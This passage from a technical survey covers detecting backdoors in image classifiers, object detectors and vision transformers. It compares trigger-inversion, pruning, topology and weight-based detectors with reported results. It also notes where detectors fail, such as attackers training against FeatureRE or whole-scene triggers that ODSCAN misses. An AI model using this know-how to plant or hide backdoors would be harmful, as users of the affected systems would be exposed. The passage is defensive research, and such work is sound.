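The threshold of 2 is rather low for a test that checks every class. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the classes were independent, about one clean ten-class network in five would have at least one class beyond the threshold by chance. A clean network with 1,283 classes would have about 29 such classes. Real mask sizes may produce fewer false alarms than this, and the experiments in *Neural Cleanse* give evidence for and against that.

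### How well the patch search works

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using a white square in the corner as the trigger. The other two came from an earlier attack on a face-recognition network. All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. But in the backdoored network with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 classes besides the real target. It flagged none in the clean version of that network, so chance alone doesn't explain them. Wang and colleagues regard the 23 classes as more vulnerable than the others.

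The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 97.5% of images, but they were often much smaller than the originals:

| Network | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

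In the first four networks, the reconstruction was in the same place as the white square. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. The penalty on size removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor, and the network may not have learned the exact shape. So a reconstruction shows one way to activate the backdoor, but it won't necessarily look like the attacker's sticker.

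The method can fail when the real trigger is large. On traffic-sign images of 32×32 pixels, the masks it reconstructed for white squares bigger than 14×14, or 19% of the image, no longer stood out from those of the clean classes. The limit depends on how hard it is to make the network assign images to the clean classes, and was 18% of the image for the ten digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces.

The outlier rule also assumes that most classes are clean. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes each had its own backdoor, the index became unreliable. The search still worked, since every affected class had a smaller mask than every clean one and the reconstructions resembled the real triggers. An inspector should therefore look at the masks as well as the index.

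If a backdoor works only on stop signs, a search over images of all classes can miss it. The inspector can instead search separately for each pair of source and target classes, which worked for a digit-recognition network with this kind of backdoor. But this takes 1,806 searches for a network with 43 classes and 999,000 for one with 1,000.

The search can also end at a poor solution that no small adjustment improves. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that this sometimes makes Neural Cleanse miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find. TopoTrigger, a method from the SRI team in TrojAI, runs the search several times and rewards candidates that differ from earlier ones. It also favours masks with few separate pieces, because a real patch is usually in one piece. A classifier then evaluates the candidates by their shape, colour and effect on the labels. The method needs reference models,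 though, and Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of these models.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

A colour filter that a person would hardly notice may still need a very large mask. For example, a trigger that halves the brightness of a 32×32-pixel image is, in the Neural Cleanse formula, a black pattern with a mask of 0.5 at all 1,024 pixels, which gives a mask size of 512. The white squares on traffic signs already blended in with the clean classes at a size of about 200, so this trigger would look less suspicious than a clean class. Warping is even harder to reconstruct. It moves the contents of the image slightly, so the new colour of each pixel depends on its neighbours, and no fixed pattern can reproduce the effect on every image.

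*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) looks for regularity inside the network instead. Its method, FeatureRE, splits the network after the last convolutional layer, so that the first part turns an image into a list of features and the second turns those features into a label. If the trigger works on any image, the second part must respond to something that all triggered images share. For example, three triggered images might have the features (0.2, 1.1, 7.0), (3.0, 0.4, 7.1) and (1.5, 2.0, 6.9). The first two features vary with the image, but the third is always about 7. If setting the third feature of a clean image to 7 changes its label to the target class, that feature carries the backdoor.

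In general, a mask m selects some of the features and t holds their shared values. Triggered images then lie close to the set of all feature lists a for which

m × a = m × t,

which is a flat surface, or hyperplane, in the space of features. To find it, FeatureRE trains a second network, F, which alters images, and adjusts the mask at the same time. The search has to meet three conditions:

- The altered images must stay close to the originals.
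- The selected features must be nearly the same in all the altered images.
- The mask may select only a small part of the features, 5% by default.

FeatureRE then copies the selected values into the features of clean images. If more than 80% of the images move to the target class, it flags the network as backdoored.

Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with several other searches, including K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse that also looks for patches. For each kind of trigger, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10:

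| Trigger | Backdoored networks K-Arm caught (of 20) | Backdoored networks FeatureRE caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 | 20 |
| Colour filter | 0 | 18 |
| Warping | 9 | 18 |
| Pattern that differs from image to image | 2 | 19 |

K-Arm flagged none of the clean networks, and FeatureRE flagged one of the 20 in each comparison. The gap on colour filters is especially useful to know because people looking at visualisations also failed to find style triggers. The evidence for large images is thin. It comes from five backdoored networks trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and FeatureRE detected four of them.

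This flexibility raises the risk of false alarms, because a network that can redraw an image can also produce changes that would fool a clean classifier. When Wang and colleagues allowed the altered images to differ more from the originals, FeatureRE caught all 20 backdoored networks in one test but flagged three of the 20 clean ones. With a stricter limit, it flagged no clean networks but missed two backdoored ones. Its accuracy fell to 65% against an attacker who had trained the network with this detector in mind.

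Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern but let the search decide where to apply them. A function φ translates the image into another representation, the mask and pattern change it there, and the inverse function translates it back:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) × φ(x) + m × Δ).

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. But a colour filter that changes every pixel could be a small change in a representation that stores the overall tint separately. The inspector doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two small networks to act as φ and its inverse, and requires that applying φ and then its inverse return nearly the original image.

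A search this flexible could find a way to repaint images instead of a backdoor, so it needs a check. UNICORN combines the inner features that the candidate trigger affects with the remaining features of other, randomly chosen images, and the network must still choose the target class. Across eight kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. This figure measures how well the triggers worked on backdoored networks, not how often UNICORN would flag a clean one.

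*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, a method that separates out the features that the network uses for ordinary images. The inspector has examples of ordinary images, but knows nothing about the backdoor features that FeatureRE and UNICORN try to isolate.

### Few images, or no access to the weights

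These searches need only one network and some clean images, so they are practical for an inspector without reference models. FeatureRE works with ten images per class, and its accuracy drops markedly with fewer. But all of these searches need the network's weights to calculate how the output responds to small changes in the trigger, so they can't be used when a supplier delivers the network as a sealed program or an online service that only returns answers.

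*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search designed for this case. The inspector chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a faint overlay, a colour filter or a warp. The program starts with a random trigger of that type and changes it at random. For a patch, it might recolour a pixel, move the patch or alter its shape. Then it runs the network on a small batch of clean images to see whether the new trigger works better.

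The attack success rate is too coarse to guide such a search. With 50 images, it moves in steps of two percentage points, and a slightly better trigger may not change any image's label. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version that reflects smaller improvements. Its correlation with the real rate is 0.9998.

DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse trigger, because a search that kept only improvements could get stuck at a mediocre one. The probability of accepting a worse trigger starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the program explores widely at first and later refines what it has found. The inspector can also search for backdoors that affect only one source class or send each class to a different target by counting successes differently.

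Popovic and colleagues say that DeBackdoor detects backdoors "almost perfectly" across the attacks, networks and image sets they tried. This result applies to the trigger types on the list. Finding no patch trigger is only weak evidence that there is no colour-filter trigger, so the inspector has to run a separate search for each type they want to rule out.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and labels it, so it gives many answers per image. The trigger might affect only one class of object, and only when it appears near that object, so the inspector has to consider which class is affected, what label it gets instead and where the trigger goes. In TrojAI's round 10, the organisers allowed ten minutes per network, but ABS, Neural Cleanse and other scanners for image classifiers took 50 hours on average.

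ODSCAN, which Reese and colleagues describe, finished in a few hundred seconds. It selects a few pairs of classes that a backdoor is most likely to connect. For each pair, it places a candidate trigger near objects of the first class and tries to make the network label them as the second class. It starts with all the candidate boxes and gradually focuses on those where the network's confidence in the second class is unusually high. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon whose shape it can adjust.

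ODSCAN was 94% accurate on 594 detectors, about half of them with backdoors, compared with 61% for six adapted image-classifier scanners. It also reached an AUC of 0.93 in round 13, where linear weight classification failed. A search that starts from scratch on each network relies less on earlier examples of similar triggers.

ODSCAN depends on its assumptions about the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on backdoors that affect the whole scene. One kind made every object disappear, another gave all objects the same wrong label, and a third filled the image with objects that weren't there. ODSCAN classified every network as clean. Many of these triggers also had a pattern, such as a chessboard, whereas ODSCAN searches for a single-colour patch.

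Their own method, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. A detector first produces a large number of overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates. DistScan counts how often each class appears among the raw boxes on clean images, and compares these shares with the shares of the classes in the training data. In a clean detector the two are similar, but training with a backdoor shifts the first, even on images without a trigger. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P for the predicted shares, Q for the training shares and M for their average, it is

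½ × Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q ln(Q/M).

If the training data contain equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, a detector that predicts 70% cars scores 0.02, and one that predicts 90% cars scores 0.10.

DistScan's accuracy averaged 97% across 288 detectors. Each threshold was the one that gave the highest accuracy on the same networks, which inflates this figure. On another 360 detectors with different attacks and architectures, its mean AUC (which does not depend on a threshold) was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

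DistScan's accuracy on Faster R-CNN, one of the two main architectures in the study, depends heavily on its settings. DistScan ignores boxes with very low confidence, and raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered its accuracy on one image set from 95% to 68%. Using whole photographs instead of cropped objects lowered it to a similar level. The inspector also needs the class frequencies of the training data, which usually means relying on the supplier's documentation.

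### The cost of searching

Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably TrojAI's leading approach as the networks grew. One likely reason is that the number of unknowns in the search doesn't depend on the network's size. For a 224×224 colour image, the mask has 50,176 values and the pattern 150,528, whether the network has a million weights or a hundred million.

The searches need far more computing time than weight tests, some of which take milliseconds. Every step runs the network on a batch of images, and the inspector has to repeat the search for each class. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face network with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. For more complicated networks it took up to 17 days.

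Much of this time goes into refining masks for classes that are obviously clean. Wang and colleagues stopped all the searches on the face network after about ten steps, then finished only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random for comparison. This took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same anomaly index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

After each round, K-Arm chooses which class to work on next. It favours classes whose mask is already small or shrinking fast, because a planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. The choice is partly random, so that classes whose masks shrink slowly at first are still tried. In one TrojAI network, the target class's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which searches from suspicious neurons.

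### Clean networks have triggers too

A small trigger that works on almost every image does not prove an attack, because clean networks often have one too. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 networks from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. These weaknesses act like planted backdoors but arise in ordinary training. The researchers counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the ones attackers use for the same kind of backdoor.

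One of these networks was a VGG-16 from the official website of the software library PyTorch. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network assign 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6%. An inspector therefore can't recognise an attack by how small the trigger is.

The success of natural triggers varied widely by type. These are averages over 20 clean networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the best result for each network:

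| Type of trigger | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 86.4 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 |
| Warping | 31.5 |
| Half of the image replaced with another picture | 99.95 |

The last row hardly shows a fault in the network. If half of a picture shows an airplane, "airplane" is a reasonable answer, and the result doesn't surprise Tao and colleagues either. The total of 315 includes such triggers, so it overstates the number of weaknesses that would worry an inspector. The patches alone are still worrying, with a success rate above 75% in all 20 networks.

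Existing scanners found fewer natural triggers. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS 53 and Pixel 65, all of them patches. A more powerful search can find planted triggers that a simpler one would miss, but it also finds more natural ones.

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They trained three networks, each on a different random 80% of the same images, and searched each network for a patch that made it classify images of one particular class as another. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two networks between 81% and 96% of the time. Apparently, the networks all learned the same superficial link between colour and class.

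This suggests a way to tell natural triggers from the attacker's. If a trigger from the suspect network also works on a clean network trained on similar data, it is probably natural, because the clean network never learned the attacker's trigger. A trigger that fails to transfer may still be natural, since natural triggers from a ResNet rarely worked on a vision transformer, a very different kind of network.

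The type of trigger is also a clue to whether someone planted it. Clean CIFAR-10 networks had no warp that worked even half the time, while planted warps in FeatureRE's tests succeeded on about 98% of images. A warp that works almost every time is therefore more suspicious than a patch that does. The trigger's appearance can help too. *Pick your Poison* shows a reconstruction for the class "airplane" that worked almost perfectly and looks like an actual airplane, from a network where nobody had poisoned that class.

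Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, compares what a trigger does inside the network with the ordinary difference between two classes. For example, speed limit signs for 30 and 80 differ only in the first digit. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap between images of the two signs so that each gets the other's label. Then it does the same for "30" signs with and without the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger imitates the ordinary difference between the signs, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, adding this step improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%. Ex-Ray could still mistake a planted trigger for a natural one if the attacker had used a familiar object that the network already associated with the target class.

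The inspector can also repair a copy of the network and try the trigger again. *Pick your Poison* bases a detector on how much repair changes a trigger's effect. Tao and colleagues' results fit with this approach. When they applied repair methods designed for planted backdoors to clean networks, the natural triggers mostly survived, since they rely on features the network also uses for its normal work.

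Training a network to resist adversarial examples weakens natural triggers, but only strong versions of this training got rid of the patches. After strong training, one ResNet had no working patch within the size limit, but its clean accuracy had fallen from 76% to 56%, a loss few suppliers would accept.

If a trigger is natural, the supplier did not plant it, but the network is still open to attack. Anyone who obtains a copy of the network can run the same search as the inspector, print the patch and stick it on a sign. Popovic and colleagues therefore treat any trigger with a high success rate as a backdoor vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it.

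## Finding the channels and directions that carry a backdoor

An inspector with a candidate trigger can run the same clean images through the network with and without it, see which parts react, and then switch those parts off. If the trigger stops working and the network still classifies ordinary images correctly, those parts carried the response. A natural trigger would probably pass the same test, so the result can't prove an attack. It does show how the network stores the behaviour, and therefore which other tests could have found it.

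### Switching off the quiet channels

Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed a method called fine-pruning in 2018. It assumes that clean and triggered images activate different neurons, so a channel that serves only the backdoor should be almost silent on clean images. To find such channels, the inspector works through these steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and average the output of each channel in one of the last layers.
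2. Sort the channels from the quietest to the most active.
3. Switch them off in that order by setting their output to zero.
4. After each removal, measure clean accuracy and, if there is a candidate trigger, its attack success rate.

Suppose a layer has five channels with average outputs of 2.1, 1.4, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.02 on clean images, and 2.0, 1.3, 0.9, 4.8 and 0.02 on triggered ones. Switching off the fifth channel changes nothing. Switching off the fourth makes the attack fail without changing clean accuracy, so the fourth channel carried the backdoor. Without a candidate trigger, an inspector can measure only clean accuracy, which is enough to find the channels the main task doesn't need, but these may be most of the channels in an over-parameterised network.

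The method fails if clean images also activate the fourth channel. If that channel's clean average were 1.6 instead of 0.05, the method would remove it fourth, after two useful channels. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, found this problem in a face-recognition network whose backdoor was triggered by a pair of sunglasses. Fine-pruning had worked on this attack in the 2018 paper. When Veldanda and Garg trained the same attack with other settings, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons, and fine-pruning only lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 96%.

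Veldanda and Garg tested nine backdoored networks and counted the defence as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20%. Fine-pruning succeeded on one of them. The test was hard because they had searched for the training settings that made each attack most effective.

Two of the nine networks recognised faces and had three triggers each: lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses. In the network where each trigger had its own target class, fine-pruning cut the success rate of the sunglasses from 100% to 0% but left the eyebrows at 82% and the lipstick at 52%. In the other network, where all three triggers led to the same class, the sunglasses still worked 95% of the time after fine-pruning. The same trigger can evidently depend on channels with low activation on clean images in one network and on channels with high activation in another.

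Fine-pruning also retrains the network on clean images after pruning, which can weaken a backdoor wherever it is. To locate the backdoor, an inspector should therefore measure the attack success rate after pruning but before retraining.

### Sensitive channels instead of quiet ones

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang published in 2021, looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. It scales the weights of many neurons up or down slightly and searches for the combination that most reduces accuracy on clean images. In a backdoored network, such changes easily push clean images into the target class. ANP removes the neurons that make this possible, however active they are on ordinary images.

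In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied both methods to 14 kinds of backdoor in networks trained on CIFAR-10. By the 20% standard, fine-pruning succeeded against ten and ANP against eleven. They trained each attack as its inventors had, which may explain why fine-pruning did so much better than in the 2020 tests. ANP most clearly outperformed fine-pruning against SIG, a fence-like pattern blended into the image. SIG's success rate was 0.9% after ANP and 79% after fine-pruning. On traffic signs, however, SIG still had a success rate of 86% after ANP.

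On CIFAR-10, ANP lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points on average, while fine-pruning lowered it by about two. So sensitivity is a better guide than low activation on clean inputs for some backdoors, but it also picks out neurons that the main task needs.

### How separate is the backdoor from the main task?

Both pruning methods need a backdoor that the inspector can remove without taking the main task with it. Zhang and colleagues measured this separation with gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how much a small change in that weight would alter the error. They averaged the gradient over a batch of triggered images (g_b) and a batch of clean ones (g_c), and calculated the angle between the two:

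angle = arccos( g_b · g_c ÷ (|g_b| × |g_c|) ).

At 90 degrees, a small training step that improves one task doesn't affect the other. In networks with millions of weights, researchers generally treat about 70 degrees as close enough to 90.

The angle helps to explain why backdoors survive further training. Let θ_b be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, and θ_c the weights at the end of training. For an over-parameterised network, the output on a triggered image x is approximately

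f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output. If later training moves the weights at right angles to this gradient, the last term is zero and the output on triggered images stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on poisoned data for ten passes and then on clean images alone for another hundred. The trigger still worked on every image, and clean accuracy reached 91%.

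Their other measure, linearity, concerns the neurons that react most to the trigger. They selected the top 3% in each layer, added random noise to the input of this small sub-network and checked how well a straight-line formula predicted the change in its output. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction. The table gives both measures for a selection of triggers, along with the attack success rate left after pruning:

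| Trigger | Linearity | Angle (degrees) | After fine-pruning (%) | After ANP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 0.47 | 42 | – | – |
| Patch | 0.99 | 79 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Blended picture | 1.00 | 73 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| Invisible noise (Lira) | 1.00 | 73 | 60.4 | 21.7 |
| Fence-like pattern (SIG) | 0.77 | 72 | 79.1 | 0.9 |
| Warping | 0.82 | 65 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Colour filter | 0.82 | 62 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
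| Reflection | 0.88 | 61 | 99.9 | 94.3 |
| Combination of ordinary features | 0.68 | 43 | 91.3 | 94.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning works best when the angle is large. The bottom row of the table supports this. Its trigger consists of ordinary features that appear together, so the network can detect it with channels it already uses, and pruning hardly affects it. Other rows fit the conclusion less well. The colour filter and the reflection have almost the same angle, yet pruning removes only one of them, and Lira resists fine-pruning despite a large angle. The angle is also an average over the whole network, so an inspector can't use it to decide which channels to look at.

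Linearity also only partly predicts how well weight analysis detects a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 clean and 30 backdoored ResNets for each of three triggers and gave the raw weights to a classifier. Its AUC was 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for blended pictures and 0.62 for warping. Warping had the lowest linearity, as they expected, but patches were easier to detect than blended pictures even though the two were equally linear.

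### Shortcuts from early to late layers

A backdoor might also show in the correlations between neurons in different layers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, treated two neurons as connected if their activity rose and fell together across many images, whether or not a weight joined them. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their activity.

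They then raised a threshold from zero and linked every pair of neurons whose distance was below it. The neurons start out separate and join into clusters as the threshold rises, and some of the links form loops. A loop counts as filled once links across it divide it into triangles. For example, if four neurons form a ring with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 between opposites, the loop appears at a threshold of 0.4 and fills at 0.7, so it persists for 0.3. Long-lived loops show structure that is hard to see in a list of correlations.

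Zheng and colleagues ran clean and triggered images through 70 clean and 70 backdoored 18-layer ResNets trained on handwritten digits. In the backdoored networks, the longest-lived loop lasted longer and clusters merged at lower thresholds, which means that neurons were more strongly correlated on average. Both differences were statistically significant at the 99% level. The longest-lived loop often contained a direct link between an early layer and a late one in backdoored networks, but hardly ever in clean ones.

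Their explanation is that neurons in early layers can recognise a small local pattern, and the decision near the output then depends heavily on whether those neurons have fired. This fits the trigger they used, a small white symbol in a corner of the image. A trigger that combines ordinary features may not leave the same trace.

An inspector has no triggered images from the attacker, so Zheng and colleagues also built a detector that works with a few clean images. It changes one pixel or small patch at a time, records how the neurons respond, and passes 12 measurements of clusters and loops to a classifier trained on reference models. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on four collections of networks that the team had trained. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier that used the correlations directly had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.97 for one that used the cluster and loop measurements.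 On networks from TrojAI's first round, the detector's AUC was 0.87 for ResNets but only 0.69 for DenseNets, another convolutional design. The shortcuts seem to be real, but they are clearer in some architectures than in others.

### Measuring how much of each layer a class uses

The NIST team in TrojAI looked for the backdoor layer by layer with the on-off patterns it had used to estimate spare capacity. At each point in the network, it counted how often the images of one class produced each pattern and calculated a utilisation:

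utilisation = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …) ÷ log₂ n.

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the patterns that occurred, and n is the number of possible patterns. The top line is the entropy in bits. For a layer with 64 channels, n is 2⁶⁴, so log₂ n is 64. If a class produces 65,536 patterns equally often, the entropy is 16 bits and the utilisation is 16 ÷ 64 = 25%.

The number of images limits the measured entropy. In the early layer that the team used for its capacity estimate, the entropy would be only 22.9 bits, or 36% of the maximum, even if all 7.84 million observations were different patterns. An inspector can therefore compare the entropy of two networks only by using the same number of images for both.

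Reese and colleagues compare four 101-layer ResNets that classified traffic signs. One was clean, one had a single colour-filter trigger, one had two colour filters and one had two polygons. The overall spread of utilisation was about the same in all four, but the backdoored networks had values of 16–18%, 18.5–19% and 29.5–31.5% that did not occur in the clean one. The lower values came from the first convolution and the steps directly after it, and the highest came from layers shortly after that. The team suggests that an inspector could concentrate on these parts of the network.

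In the network with one colour filter, the team also compared the patterns that clean and filtered images of the same sign produced in an early layer. Only 35 of the frequent patterns occurred in both sets, although a person would see the same sign. This small overlap may not mean that the backdoor has a separate representation, because the filter changes the colour of every pixel and a clean network might also respond to filtered images with new patterns.

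For now, this method is a research tool. The comparison included only one clean network, so we can't tell whether the gaps in its values are typical. Measuring each network took 24.46 minutes on average and up to 140.6 GB of memory, and a person then had to inspect the results by eye.

### One direction in a vision transformer

Vision transformers provide the most direct evidence of how a network stores a backdoor. Unlike convolutional networks, they cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the others, which the network uses to produce its answer. Each layer adds its result to the tokens instead of replacing them. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that many defences that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision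 transformers.

They studied public backdoored networks with 12 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and assumed that they knew the trigger. To compute the backdoor direction r for a layer, they ran N images through the network with and without the trigger and averaged the differences:

r = (1/N) × Σ (activations with the trigger − activations without it).

Suppose the trigger changes one image's activations from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 4) and another's from (3, 0, 1) to (3, 1, 5). The differences are (0, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 4), and their mean is r = (0, 0.5, 4). Subtracting removes what belongs to each image and leaves what the trigger adds. Karayalçin and colleagues computed r for the class token alone and for all the tokens together.

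A difference between two averages doesn't prove that the network uses it, so they intervened in two ways. In the first, called steering, they added r to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered ones, in a single layer. These are the averages over the 33 networks whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time:

- Adding r to all the tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, almost as many as the real trigger (97.7%). Adding it to the class token alone sent 67.6%.
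- Subtracting r from all the tokens returned 53.8% of triggered images to their correct class, up from 2.1%. With the class token alone, the figure was 21.3%.

In the second, they removed the direction from the weights. If r has been scaled to length 1, the new version of each weight matrix W that adds to the tokens is

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

This removes the part along r from what a layer writes to the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. If r is (0, 0, 1), for instance, an output of (3, 1, 5) becomes (3, 1, 0). The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the blended-picture attack on the CIFAR-100 networks survived.

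This is strong evidence that a single direction controls the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents only the trigger. The detailed results for one group of CIFAR-100 networks include the share of genuine target-class images that the network still recognised:

| Trigger | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Target class recognised before (%) | Target class recognised after (%) |
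|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.7 | 0.0 | 91 | 70 |
| Patch (TrojanNN) | 99.7 | 0.0 | 90 | 0 |
| Blended picture | 99.5 | 53.9 | 92 | 81 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 75.8 | 0.0 | 75 | 14 |
| Faint pattern that varies by image (SSBA) | 98.0 | 0.1 | 89 | 74 |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 98.2 | 0.0 | 73 | 38 |

After the removal, the TrojanNN network no longer recognised any real image of its target class. This is easy to miss in the overall clean accuracy, which falls by at most one percentage point from this loss because the class makes up only one-hundredth of the test set. The direction apparently contains some of the information the network uses to recognise the target class, particularly for TrojanNN and warping. An inspector who repeats the experiment should check accuracy on the target class separately.

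They would also have to use a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one, and Karayalçin and colleagues did not test whether an imperfect reconstruction gives the same direction.

### Patches and distributed triggers take different routes

Karayalçin and colleagues followed the trigger through the network by steering in one layer at a time. For triggers that look the same in every image, such as a patch or a blended picture, steering all the tokens worked from the earliest layers. Steering the class token did nothing at first and then began to work within two or three layers. Information about the trigger reaches the class token in these layers.

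This happens earlier for warping, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed triggers. These distributed triggers alter the whole image slightly, so the network can probably detect them in each patch of the image separately. To detect a fixed pattern, it needs a different detector for each position and then has to combine the results, which is likely why the signal comes later. The order was similar across image sets and shares of poisoned data. In two other kinds of transformer, the class signal also appeared around the middle layers for warping and only in the last few layers for a patch trigger.

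The distinction also affects what an inspector can find without knowing the trigger. The researchers made adversarial examples by changing each pixel of clean images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels until the network's label changed. In one CIFAR-100 network with a BPP backdoor, 41% of these images reached the target class, and the changes inside the network pointed strongly along the backdoor direction. With a warping trigger, only 4% reached the target class, but those images also followed the backdoor direction. With a patch trigger, the images that reached the target class mostly did so by another route, because such small changes can imitate a faint trigger but not a visible sticker.

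### A score from the weights alone

Because distributed triggers reach the class token early, they may leave a mark in the early weights. Karayalçin and colleagues turned this into a test that needs neither images nor a trigger. Let cᵢ be the final layer's row of weights for class i, and W the matrix through which an early layer writes to the tokens. The product cᵢᵀW shows how directly that layer can raise or lower the score for class i. The test counts the entries of this product whose size exceeds a threshold t, adds up the counts over the first few layers to get a score sᵢ, and compares the two highest-scoring classes:

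Z = (highest score − second highest) ÷ (standard deviation of all scores except the highest).

If the standard deviation is smaller than t, the test divides by t instead. A Z above 3 marks the top class as a suspected target. For example, if the scores are 20, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the standard deviation of the last five is 1.41, so Z = 15 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 10.6.

The test takes about a minute per network. It easily found the warping and BPP backdoors, with the correct target class, for many choices of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was often borderline, and patch triggers such as TrojanNN left no visible sign. We would expect this from the steering results, since information about a patch reaches the class token late.

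Zhang and colleagues' weight classifier had the opposite strengths: it detected every patch but did poorly on warping. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different architectures and looked for different things, but a clean result from either is only weak evidence against the triggers it tends to miss. Karayalçin and colleagues demonstrate their score on backdoored networks. Without matching results for clean networks, an inspector can't tell how often a value above 3 is a false alarm, especially after trying many combinations of settings.

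### A few channels, or a direction across many?

A channel is a direction that is zero in every other channel, so a backdoor that sits in a few channels is a direction concentrated in those channels. An inspector with a candidate trigger can measure this concentration in any layer by squaring the direction's entries and computing each one's share of the total. In the example with r = (0, 0.5, 4), the squares are 0, 0.25 and 16, so the third channel accounts for 98% of the total. A direction spread evenly over 512 channels would have 0.2% in each.

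Both extremes probably occur. In convolutional networks, backdoors are often concentrated enough for pruning to work, and switching off a few channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds disabled most backdoors in the earlier tests on CIFAR-10. There is less reason to expect this in transformers, because nothing ties a feature to a single number in a token. How concentrated a backdoor is also depends on the trigger, as the combination of ordinary features shows, and on the training, since the same sunglasses trigger survived pruning in some networks but not in others. An inspector who does not know the trigger or the training settings has no basis for assuming either form.

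A backdoor is hard to find by reading kernels even when it is concentrated in one output channel. In a late ResNet layer, one output channel has 512 kernels of 3×3 weights, and the backdoor may lie in how they combine, with no single kernel looking odd. If the backdoor's direction is spread over all 512 output channels, it involves all 262,144 kernels in the layer.

Knowing the direction would make that layer easier to read. In principle, the inspector can multiply each output channel's kernels by that channel's entry in r, then sum over the output channels to get one kernel for each input channel. Together, these kernels show what the layer responds to along the backdoor direction. The inspector would then have 512 kernels to look at instead of 262,144, but would still have to work out what the input channels represent.

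## What no test of a trained network can guarantee

The tests described so far look for traces that known backdoors tend to leave, such as a raised row in the final layer or a class that a very small patch can reach. When attackers learn to avoid one trace, researchers look for another. Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can plant a backdoor that no existing or future test will find.

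### What "undetectable" means

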